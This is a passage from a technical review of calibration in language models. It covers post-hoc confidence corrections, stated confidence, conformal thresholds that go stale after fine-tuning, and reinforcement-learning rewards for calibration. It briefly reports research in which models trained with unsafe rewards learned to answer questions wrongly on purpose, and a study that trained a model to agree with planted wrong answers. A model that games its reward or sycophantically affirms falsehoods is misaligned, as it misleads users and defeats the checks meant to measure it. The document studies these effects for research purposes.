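Discarding every example on which the base and tuned models disagree can waste much of the data. In the models that *SupportCal* examined, the median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Calibration improved as the researchers returned up to about half of the disagreements to the fit, then got worse as they approached the full set.

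SupportCal therefore gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1, which is the product of two factors. The first is the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer divided by its probability for its own answer. If these are 0.4 and 0.5, the factor is 0.8. The second is the average of the same ratio across a few other base models. If that average is 0.7, the question counts as 0.56 of an agreement. The extra models run only while the temperature is being fitted, so using the corrected model takes no more computation than ordinary temperature scaling.

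The paper is also a useful outside test of DACA. This table gives its average ECEs in percent.

| Method | MedMCQA, 12 models | MathQA, 7 models |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected option probabilities | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Confidence stated in one reply | 38.3 | 52.2 |
| Stated confidence combined over five replies | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| Predictions combined over reordered options | 18.0 | 7.5 |
| DACA | 6.7 | 7.8 |
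| SupportCal | 5.1 | 5.7 |

DACA achieved most of the improvement, and SupportCal's weights usually added one or two points. For Yi 1.5 9B on MathQA, however, DACA reduced ECE only from 37.3% to 19.8%, while SupportCal reached 11.3%. On three-way sentiment classification of tweets, both methods left average ECE at 15% or more. The comparison includes no temperature fitted on labels, so it does not show how much of the remaining error a single temperature could have removed.

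Even perfect weights leave errors that ECE understates, as the 100-question example shows. After DACA, every answer has a confidence of 0.75, although the tuned model is right on 85% of the questions where the base model agrees and 65% of those where it disagrees. Confidence is therefore 10 points too low in the first group and 10 points too high in the second, but ECE is only 6 points because the two errors partly cancel.

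*DiCal* uses a separate temperature for questions on which the base and tuned models disagree. The target confidence for each question is the product of two estimates. The first is the chance that either model's answer is right, which is the base model's total probability for the two answers. The second is the chance that, if one of the two is right, it is the tuned model's. To estimate this, DiCal finds the layer after which the two models' predictions separate sharply and measures how strongly the later layers support each answer. If the base model gives the two answers 0.5 and 0.3, and the later layers favour the tuned model's answer by 60 to 40, the target is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$.

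On MMLU, DiCal reduced the ECE of Qwen3.5 9B from 13.8% to 0.7%, which is close to what a perfectly calibrated model would score by chance on a test of that size. This is the paper's headline result, and the average over models may be less impressive. DiCal also needs more access than DACA because it reads the models' inner layers, so it cannot calibrate a closed model such as GPT-4o. The base model must also answer every new question to determine which temperature to apply.

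### Asking the model for a number

If a provider returns only text, there are no logits to divide by a temperature. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared two alternatives on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama-2-70B-Chat. One was to sample ten answers and use the share that agreed in meaning as the confidence. The other was to prompt the model for an answer and the probability that it was right. In some prompts they asked for two or four guesses, each with a probability, and used the most probable one.

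Temperature scaling can also correct stated probabilities. With two outcomes, right and wrong, it raises the odds to the power $1/T$. A stated probability of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. At $T = 2$ these become about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 0.81.

The table gives GPT-4's ECE in percent before and after one fitted temperature, on trivia questions, science exam questions and TruthfulQA.

| Source of confidence | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
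|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 7.8 → 6.7 | 21.9 → 16.5 | 44.5 → 33.4 |
| One guess with a probability | 2.4 → 3.8 | 20.1 → 8.4 | 35.0 → 15.6 |
| Two guesses | 2.5 → 3.4 | 14.0 → 4.8 | 31.5 → 11.2 |
| Four guesses | 4.1 → 3.9 | 5.6 → 5.9 | 19.8 → 14.4 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated throughout, and asking for several guesses usually helped on the harder questions. Tian and colleagues took that idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after considering other answers. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step first did not help.

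The prompts did more to match GPT-4's confidence to its accuracy than to help that confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured this separation by ranking answers from most to least confident and averaging the accuracy as more of them were included. On trivia, the score was slightly lower when GPT-4 stated its confidence in one guess than when confidence was estimated from samples (0.937 and 0.950). Stated confidence scored slightly higher on science (0.843 and 0.820) and clearly higher only on TruthfulQA (0.622 and 0.462). For Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, stating a probability halved ECE but worsened this score.

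Sampling was also at a disadvantage in the comparison after temperature scaling, because when all ten samples agree, the confidence is exactly 1 and stays 1 at any temperature. The results show that stated confidence beats a rough count of samples, but not that it beats a temperature applied to real logits, which Tian and colleagues did not have for the closed models.

When both kinds of confidence were available, stated numbers were often less well calibrated than probabilities. In the *SupportCal* comparison, which used multiple-choice questions and models with 4 to 34 billion parameters, confidence stated in one reply was on average less well calibrated than even the uncorrected option probabilities. Combining five replies made it slightly better calibrated than those probabilities on MedMCQA, but still much worse on MathQA. In the DACA experiments on MMLU, the largest model, Llama 3 70B,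 was slightly better calibrated when it stated its confidence (11.2%, against 12.9% uncorrected). It therefore seems reasonable to ask a large model for a number if its probabilities are hidden, but better to use a small model's probabilities when they are available.

Tian and colleagues had models express confidence by choosing from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely" instead of giving numbers, then converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. They also tried replacing each phrase with its actual accuracy on held-out questions, which is histogram binning with phrases as the bins. This reduced GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA to 8.2%, lower than with any of the numerical prompts, but it requires labels.

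*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2026) tries to correct stated confidence without labels. It builds on the finding that models too readily accept claims they know little about. The method asks the model to propose alternative answers and state its confidence in each answer separately. The corrected confidence is the model's confidence in its original answer divided by the total for all the answers. If the model gives 0.9 to its original answer and 0.8 and 0.7 to two alternatives, the corrected confidence is $0.9 / 2.4$, or 0.375. The correction suits the chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, whose confidences in four competing options added up to far more than 100%.

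### Free-text answers

Temperature scaling needs a fixed set of options, which a written answer lacks. One solution is to create two options by asking the model whether its answer is right, as in P(True). Luo and colleagues did this for DACA on TruthfulQA, using the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from a base model and a tuned one. They counted a question as a disagreement if one model accepted the answer and the other rejected it. For Qwen2.5 32B, ECE fell from 31.0% to 5.2%.

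*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the base model re-score the text that the tuned model wrote. The confidence then comes from the better-calibrated base model, while the user still receives the tuned model's answer. A second version replaces the base model with a small trained projection of the tuned model's hidden states. Average ECE was 42.9% lower than with the best earlier label-free method. However, any score computed from the probability of a text still depends on its wording.

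### A model trained to agree with wrong answers

The repairs so far assume that post-training changed confidence in a fairly regular way. Sahoo (2026) tried to produce worse damage in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by training Qwen3 8B with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. A control model received SFT on correct trivia answers, and a third model had no further training.

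He then applied matrix scaling, which lets every option's new score depend on all the old ones. He fitted it on 200 labelled MMLU questions and tested it on 800 others. ECE fell by 40% to 64%, and accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points, or 12 to 24 questions. The method had overfitted badly in the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-100, where it had 10,100 parameters to fit, but with four options it has only 20. Matrix scaling can change the model's answers, and may have raised accuracy by correcting a bias towards particular letters.

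After the correction, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042 and the control 0.037. These scores can't support Sahoo's interpretation of the difference as damage that matrix scaling cannot undo. With 800 questions in 11 equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.04 by chance, and its score would typically vary by about 0.01 from one test set to another, so this test can't distinguish either model from a perfectly calibrated one. The model with no further training scored worse than both, at 0.060, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sycophancy training caused the lasting error.

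There may also have been little damage to repair. On the full 1,000 questions, the uncorrected ECEs were 0.097 for the untrained model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic model. The sycophantic model did not differ significantly from either of the others ($p = 0.38$ and $0.41$). Before training, the model had corrected the planted wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the effect. The experiment also covers only one model and one training run, with a deliberately artificial reward. It is evidence that 200 labels can improve calibration on four-option questions, but it provides almost no evidence about whether sycophancy leaves errors that cannot be repaired.

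### Corrections that expire

A correction fits the outputs of one set of weights, but developers keep updating models. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) studied what happens to an old correction when fine-tuning continues. They measured coverage in conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of answers instead of one answer with a confidence. The set should contain the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90%.

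To build the sets, the developer runs the model on, say, 200 labelled questions and notes the probability it gives to each correct answer. The threshold is the 181st highest of these 200 probabilities. For a new question, the set includes every option whose probability is at or above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.10 and the options have probabilities of 0.62, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, the set contains the first two. As long as new questions resemble the 200 and the model stays the same, coverage, the share of test questions whose set contains the right answer, will be at least 90% on average.

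Shihab and colleagues fitted thresholds for six language tasks on Pythia 1.4B, then fine-tuned the model on one of them, which was to judge whether film reviews are positive. With the old thresholds, mean coverage over the six tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.67, while mean accuracy changed by at most five points. On the task of deciding whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34.

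This example, from a single training run, makes accuracy look more robust than it was. The model began that task with 30% accuracy, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. It began two other tasks, each with two options, at 39% and 49%, so accuracy had little room to fall on half the tasks. The prediction sets must also have contained nearly every option from the start to reach 90% coverage.

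The results across five models and seven sequences of tasks are better evidence. Coverage fell by 20.6 points on average and accuracy by 5.4. Llama 3 8B lost 31 points of coverage and 3 of accuracy on the same six tasks. Methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks did not solve the problem. On the hardest sequence, mixing in 5% of the old training data limited the loss of accuracy to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8.

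Refitting the thresholds restored most of the lost coverage. With the old thresholds, Llama 3 8B lost 33.1 points of coverage on that sequence. One new threshold shared by all tasks reduced the loss to 5.6 points. A new threshold for each task reduced it to 4.8 points when fitted on 50 labelled examples per task, and to 1.8 points when fitted on 200. The model still had the information needed for good coverage, and only the thresholds were out of date.

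Coverage and calibration are different properties. A prediction set that always contains every option has perfect coverage but is useless. The study did not test how an old temperature performs after an update, but a temperature has the same weakness as a threshold, because both are fitted to the logits the model produced at the time. A developer who fine-tunes a model every month should expect to refit the temperature after each update.

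### Information in the hidden states

Temperature scaling can correct the level of a model's confidence but barely improves its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model's hidden states might hold more information about which answers are right than its output probabilities do. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues tested this in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) on five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

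They gave each model a question followed by one candidate answer and recorded the hidden state at the last token, roughly two thirds of the way through the layers. For each of 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right answer. They then averaged these 50 differences to get a direction in the space of hidden states. They scored a new answer by measuring how far its hidden state lies along that direction, without changing the model's weights.

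On 1,999 pairs of science questions and answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.693 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose among the options, the model's accuracy on science questions rose from 41.0% to 61.1%. On TruthfulQA, the five models' accuracies rose from 29–40% to 72–81%.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much information the outputs leave out. The direction uses 50 labelled examples, whereas the log probability uses none. The log probability of a whole answer also depends on its wording, so P(True) or the probability of an option letter would have been a stronger baseline. On TruthfulQA, the true answers may also share a cautious style, so a direction could separate them from false answers by style alone.

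The directions' limited transfer between tests is consistent with that worry. Directions fitted on science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to one another in three of the five models. In the three smaller models, the science direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for TruthfulQA's own direction. On a test of plausible sentence endings, it reduced accuracy by 11 to 27 points. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent several separate kinds of correctness. A simpler possibility is that each direction partly reflects how one test's right and wrong answers were written.

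The method also failed on free text. The researchers sampled several answers to each trivia question and used the science direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most likely answer. Picking a correct answer whenever one was sampled would have reached 46.7%. The researchers attribute the failure to the difference in format between short exam answers and generated sentences. They suggest fitting the direction on answers in the format it will score, but have not tested this. The scores are also not probabilities, so even where they separate right answers from wrong ones, a developer would still need labelled answers to turn them into calibrated confidence.

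## Repairs that retrain the model

Retraining can correct the level of a model's confidence, as temperature scaling does, and can also make the model better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it may make the model less accurate.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, repair it by training the preference-tuned model further on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Their objective adds a calibration term to the usual fine-tuning loss:

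$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECE}}$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the correct answer letter. The second is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and a set of targets based on its accuracy. To set the targets, the procedure sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence and calculates the accuracy in each bin. If the model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with a confidence between 0.9 and 1, the target for its chosen answer on those questions becomes 0.7, and the other options share the remaining 0.3. A model trained on the second term alone ended up guessing at random, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

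Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) sets $\lambda$ to 0 because the calibration term made little difference there, so despite its name it is ordinary SFT on answer letters. Regularized CFT (RCFT) sets $\lambda$ to 1 and also trains the model to predict the wording of the questions, which raises accuracy much more than CFT does. Both train on 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other tests. The table gives ECE in percent, first on 2,000 other questions from the same three tests and then on unfamiliar science questions from ARC-Challenge.

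| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 19.5 / 12.1 | 11.3 / 6.8 | 2.4 / 6.9 | 9.0 / 8.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 / 8.5 | 6.0 / 2.2 | 3.8 / 3.3 | 4.7 / 6.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 / 13.3 | 6.7 / 11.6 | 5.4 / 2.3 | 9.9 / 7.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 / 13.2 | 8.0 / 9.9 | 6.5 / 4.2 | 9.8 / 7.3 |

CFT had the lowest calibration error on familiar questions for all four models. On unfamiliar questions, temperature scaling matched it for Llama and beat it for Vicuna. When Xiao and colleagues averaged the error over every answer option, temperature scaling also beat CFT on familiar questions for all four models, so CFT's advantage depends partly on the measure.

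CFT raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on familiar questions and 2 to 9 points on unfamiliar ones. It also did not clearly undo the preference training. In GPT-4's comparisons of chat responses, the CFT version won for two models and the original version won for the other two.

### The accuracy threshold

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between CFT and RCFT with a threshold. Let $\pi^*$ be the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than $\pi^*$ is in the calibratable regime, where it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A more accurate model is in the non-calibratable regime and must keep some calibration error. They also prove that, for any accuracy, some model has a calibration error of at most

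$$2\,\bigl|\text{ACC}(\pi^*) - \text{ACC}(\pi)\bigr|.$$

For example, if the threshold is 60%, a model with 65% accuracy need not have an error above 10 points. On this account, the preference-tuned models started below the threshold and CFT kept them there. RCFT moved them above it, raising the Llama model's accuracy on familiar questions from 62% to 83%.

The two regimes exist because of how $\pi^*$ is defined. The theory does not determine where the threshold lies or establish that accuracy and calibration conflict in general. A model that is right on 83% of such questions could, like the constant forecaster, assign 0.83 confidence to every answer and have an ECE of zero. The threshold can therefore only limit what a particular network and training method achieve without a later correction.

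RCFT is weak evidence even for that limit. On ARC-Challenge, the Llama model was no more accurate after RCFT than after CFT (79.9% versus 80.0%). The large gain on familiar questions may have come from regularities specific to those tests, and the higher ECE may have come from more intensive training.

### Rewards for right answers only

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) created a new calibration problem. It normally gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence the model states. As on most benchmarks, "I don't know" also earns 0, so expressing doubt never increases the reward.

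Most of this training uses GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked a Qwen3 8B model during GRPO training on mathematics. Its average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Across five mathematics tests, their measure of overconfidence, which uses only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Fewer answers may have fallen into the overconfident bins while the gap between confidence and accuracy in those bins grew.

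Ma and colleagues argue that the reward itself forces this result, because it is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response. But any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so the concentration must come partly from how training proceeds.

Three papers measured stated confidence before and after RLVR: *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the change in ECE.

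| Paper and model | Tasks like those in training | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B model | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B model | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.59 |

On familiar tasks, higher accuracy can offset higher confidence, so that ECE doesn't reveal the increase in confidence, as happened with Llama 3 after PPO. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE rose in every case. The 30B model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 54.0% to 59.9%, while its ECE rose from 0.248 to 0.400. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose from 0.79 to almost 1. After training, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

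### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues reward the stated confidence as well as the answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a probability $q$ that it is right. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

Take one answer with a probability $p$ of being right. A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

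$$p\bigl[1 - (1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $q = p$. If the answer is 70% likely to be right, stating 0.7 scores 0.49 on average, stating 0.5 scores 0.45 and stating 1 scores 0.40. When $q = p$, the average score is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

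The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer with 0.7 confidence loses 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence loses nothing. Even with a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, the logarithmic score gives a deliberate mistake a higher reward than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of success is below about 65%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, derive the general condition for a proper reward to be safe from this trick: even at the lowest confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With a Brier penalty of weight $k$, a right answer at that confidence earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so $k$ can be at most 1, the weight RLCR uses. In their experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards learned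 to answer some questions wrongly on purpose.

They also show that safe rewards can favour different errors. One of their rewards is $c$ for a right answer given with confidence $c$ and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.5, overstating it by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while understating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.032. With the Brier reward, either error lowers it by 0.04. Models tended to err in the direction that their reward penalized less.

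RLCR greatly improved calibration in Damani and colleagues' experiments. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, ECE was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after RLVR. On six unfamiliar datasets, it was 0.21 after RLCR and 0.46 after RLVR. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A separate classifier trained to judge the RLVR model's answers had an ECE of 0.07 but required running a second large model.

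### Separate signals for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a reward combining accuracy and calibration pulls the model in opposite directions. If an overconfident model's more confident responses are more often right, making the right responses more likely raises its average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it.

The proof covers a single training step and holds accuracy fixed when calculating the direction that improves calibration, although higher accuracy also narrows the calibration gap. Under RLCR's formula, accuracy and calibration have the same final optimum, so the conflict could make training harder without forcing a permanent trade-off.

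Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) computes one advantage for a response's reasoning and answer tokens and another for its confidence tokens. The first depends only on whether the answer is correct. The second depends only on how close the stated confidence is to a target, which is a weighted average of the response's own correctness and the success rate of its group. If 6 of 8 responses are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's success rate makes the signal less noisy, while the response's own correctness teaches the model to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

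DCPO measures closeness by absolute difference, which Tan, Lin and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. If the model in this example can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, it should state a confidence of 0.75. But its average error would then be 0.1875, compared with 0.125 if it stated 0.875, so the reward favours some overconfidence.

In practice, DCPO still had higher accuracy than RLCR across the five mathematics tests (60.8% compared with 56.5%) and a lower ECE (0.128 compared with 0.139).

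### The cost in accuracy

Ma and colleagues conclude that joint training noticeably reduces accuracy. Other comparisons mostly contradict this. The table gives accuracy in percent on tasks like those in training.

| Tests | RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4 | 56.5 | 60.8 |
| Ma and colleagues, programming | 51.4 | 48.2 | 51.5 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | – |
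| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | – |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics, 7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | – |
| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics, 30B | 83.3 | 82.6 | – |

Much of RLCR's accuracy loss in Ma and colleagues' mathematics results may come from the prompt. Their RLVR model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, as RLCR models always do. When both models had to state their confidence, RLCR scored only 0.9 points lower than RLVR.

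DCPO also states its confidence and did not lose accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation of signals, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 0.258. But Wang, Luo and colleagues started from the same Qwen3 8B model and found that RLCR did not reduce accuracy and that DCPO had no accuracy advantage. Whether joint training noticeably reduces accuracy therefore seems to depend on the training setup.

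Accuracy losses were sometimes larger on unfamiliar tasks. Finlay and colleagues' 30B model scored 42.8% on GPQA after RLCR, compared with 59.9% after RLVR, though their 7B model showed no such loss. In Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a short round of SFT before RLCR improved calibration but reduced accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect the SFT made the model lose earlier abilities.

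### Changing the advantage estimate

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) change how GRPO calculates the advantage, without using the model's stated confidence. Ordinary GRPO gives every right response in a group the same advantage, however confident the model was. They show that this amounts to maximizing the total confidence gap between right and wrong responses, where confidence is the average log probability per token.

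The total confidence gap between right and wrong responses can grow while their ranking gets worse. If two pairs of responses each have a gap of 1, the right response has higher confidence in both. Gaps of 4 and −1 give a larger total, but the wrong response now has higher confidence in the second pair. GRPO can therefore improve its objective while AUROC falls. This happened in the reported training runs, although the argument does not prove that it must.

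Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) replaces the total gap with a logistic loss on each gap $t$:

$$\ln\bigl(1 + e^{-t/\tau}\bigr)$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how quickly the loss flattens out. With $\tau = 1$, the total loss is 0.63 for gaps of 1 and 1, and 1.33 for gaps of 4 and −1. The new advantage is largest for correct responses with low confidence and wrong responses with high confidence. CAPO also excludes correct responses to which the base model assigns very low probability, because they may be lucky guesses. It excludes wrong responses with very high probability too, because they may contain only a small slip. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early or fell.

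For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, AUROC on AIME 2025 was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO. For one with 7 billion, it was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. CAPO's accuracy across six mathematics tests was similar to GRPO's or better. When the researchers used confidence to choose among several sampled answers to AIME problems, CAPO scored 5 points higher than GRPO at both sizes, a difference of only about three of the 60 problems.

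CAPO improves the ranking of responses to the same question, but it doesn't make confidence match accuracy, so a developer would still need labelled answers to turn its scores into calibrated probabilities.

### Habitual confidence values

A reward can correct only the confidence values that a model produces during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. The stated confidence of all three models clustered at a few high values, even for wrong answers, and was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses.

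After RLCR, the model still largely relied on the same few confidence values. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve, because the model mainly shifted among those values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The reason lies in how the model learns from its own samples. If it states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that value's logit is

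$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $\bar u$ is the average over all values. Suppose an answer is 30% likely to be right, and the model can state only 0.95 or 0.3. If it states 0.3 half the time, the push towards 0.3 is 0.106. If it does so 1% of the time, the push is 0.004, even though 0.3 is the right value.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 responses to each question and assigns each a confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each confidence value. The model learns to state these confidences for all responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

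Starting RLCR from CalibSFT reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy rose slightly on both. CalibSFT alone was less useful on unfamiliar tasks, where it improved ECE but reduced AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

Finlay and colleagues ask a model for its confidence before and after it works on a problem, because it has more information afterward. In CALIBER, the target for the first estimate is the group's success rate, and the target for the second is whether the finished answer is correct. If 6 of 8 responses are right, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, while the second is 1 for each right response and 0 for each wrong one. Here too, the first estimate collapsed to a handful of values when all the rewards started together, so the researchers trained it alone for the first 100 to 400 steps.

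The final confidence of their 7B model had an ECE of 0.028 on mathematics, compared with 0.092 for RLCR. These figures somewhat understate the error of every method, because the researchers used the same questions to choose which checkpoint to report. On unfamiliar tests, ECE was also lower than RLCR's: 0.093 compared with 0.149 on GPQA, 0.082 with 0.161 on trivia, and 0.296 with 0.546 on SimpleQA. Accuracy on mathematics was 0.9 points below RLVR for the 7B model and 1.6 points below for the 30B model.

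Swapping the two targets made little difference to the 7B model's ECE on mathematics, but increased ECE on all three unfamiliar tests for both model sizes. This supports matching each target to what the model knows at that point. The second number still differed little from the first on unfamiliar tests. In the 7B model, it averaged 5.0 points higher after a right answer and 3.6 points lower after a wrong one.

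### Overconfident by one measure, underconfident by another

The same reasoning model can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how researchers measure its confidence and which answer they score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions 50 times each. On every question, 30 responses agree on one answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The most common answer is right on 90 questions, and every response states a confidence of 0.95. The model looks overconfident if researchers compare that stated confidence with the accuracy of single responses, which is 54%. It looks underconfident if they use the 60% agreement among responses as its confidence and score only the most common answer, which is right 90% of the time.

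The model's semantic confidence is 0.60, but its most common answer is right 90% of the time, so by this measure it is underconfident by 30 points. Its stated confidence is 41 points too high, because a single response is right only 54% of the time. The underconfidence that the Apple researchers found on grade-school word problems was in semantic confidence.

Test difficulty can also change whether a model is judged overconfident or underconfident, because the same stated confidence may be too low for an easy test and too high for a hard one.

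The effect of training on calibration can depend on how confidence is measured. After GRPO, the overconfidence score that Ma and colleagues measured rose when they used token probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when they used the model's stated confidence. The trained model's token probabilities were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.749 compared with 0.532 for its stated confidence.

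## Whether calibration is independent of capability

Many models became more accurate during reinforcement learning while their calibration got worse, and some improved on both. Whether calibration is independent of capability can be read as three questions: whether more capable models tend to be better calibrated, whether a developer can correct a model's confidence without changing its answers, and whether a calibration method can help someone get more use out of their system even if the answers stay the same. Evidence on one of these questions settles little about the other two.

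### Accuracy and calibration across models

Ren and colleagues examined whether tests that developers present as measures of safety mostly measure capability. They collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. They found the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models, and used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. This component accounted for 78.3% of the variation among base models and 70.8% among chat models. Finally, they computed the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between the capabilities score and each safety measure.

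They call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% across the chat models.

Each calibration measure was correlated with accuracy on the same test, which was MMLU for the language models and ImageNet for 44 image classifiers. Signs were flipped where needed so that a positive correlation means more accurate models scored better on the measure.

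| Models | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 20.1% | 95.5% |
| Base models | 2.5% | 98.6% |
| Image classifiers | 15.2% | 98.5% |

Across models, accuracy on MMLU correlated only weakly with RMS calibration error. The result was similar on other datasets and after temperature tuning. Pure noise in the calibration measure would also produce a weak correlation, but MMLU is large enough to make that explanation unlikely.

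The Brier score gives the opposite impression because it adds refinement to the squared calibration error. If a model's overall accuracy is $A$, the refinement of its chosen answers is at most $A(1-A)$, which shrinks quickly as accuracy rises above one half. A model that is right 55% of the time and always assigns its answer a probability of 0.55 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.2475. A model that is right 85% of the time and always assigns 0.95 is overconfident by 10 points, but its score is $0.1275 + 0.01 = 0.1375$, which is much better. Even if it assigned every answer a probability of 1, its score would rise only to 0.15.

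Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score can compare different corrections of one model, but is misleading as a measure of calibration across models. Some recent studies use it to compare calibration across models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions and scored the confidence they stated. They report that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. However, both models had a Brier score of 0.103, so their scores do not show that Claude was better calibrated.

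Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25%. This doesn't by itself show bad calibration, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Refinement can account for at most 0.25 of that, so its RMS calibration error must have been at least 34 percentage points.

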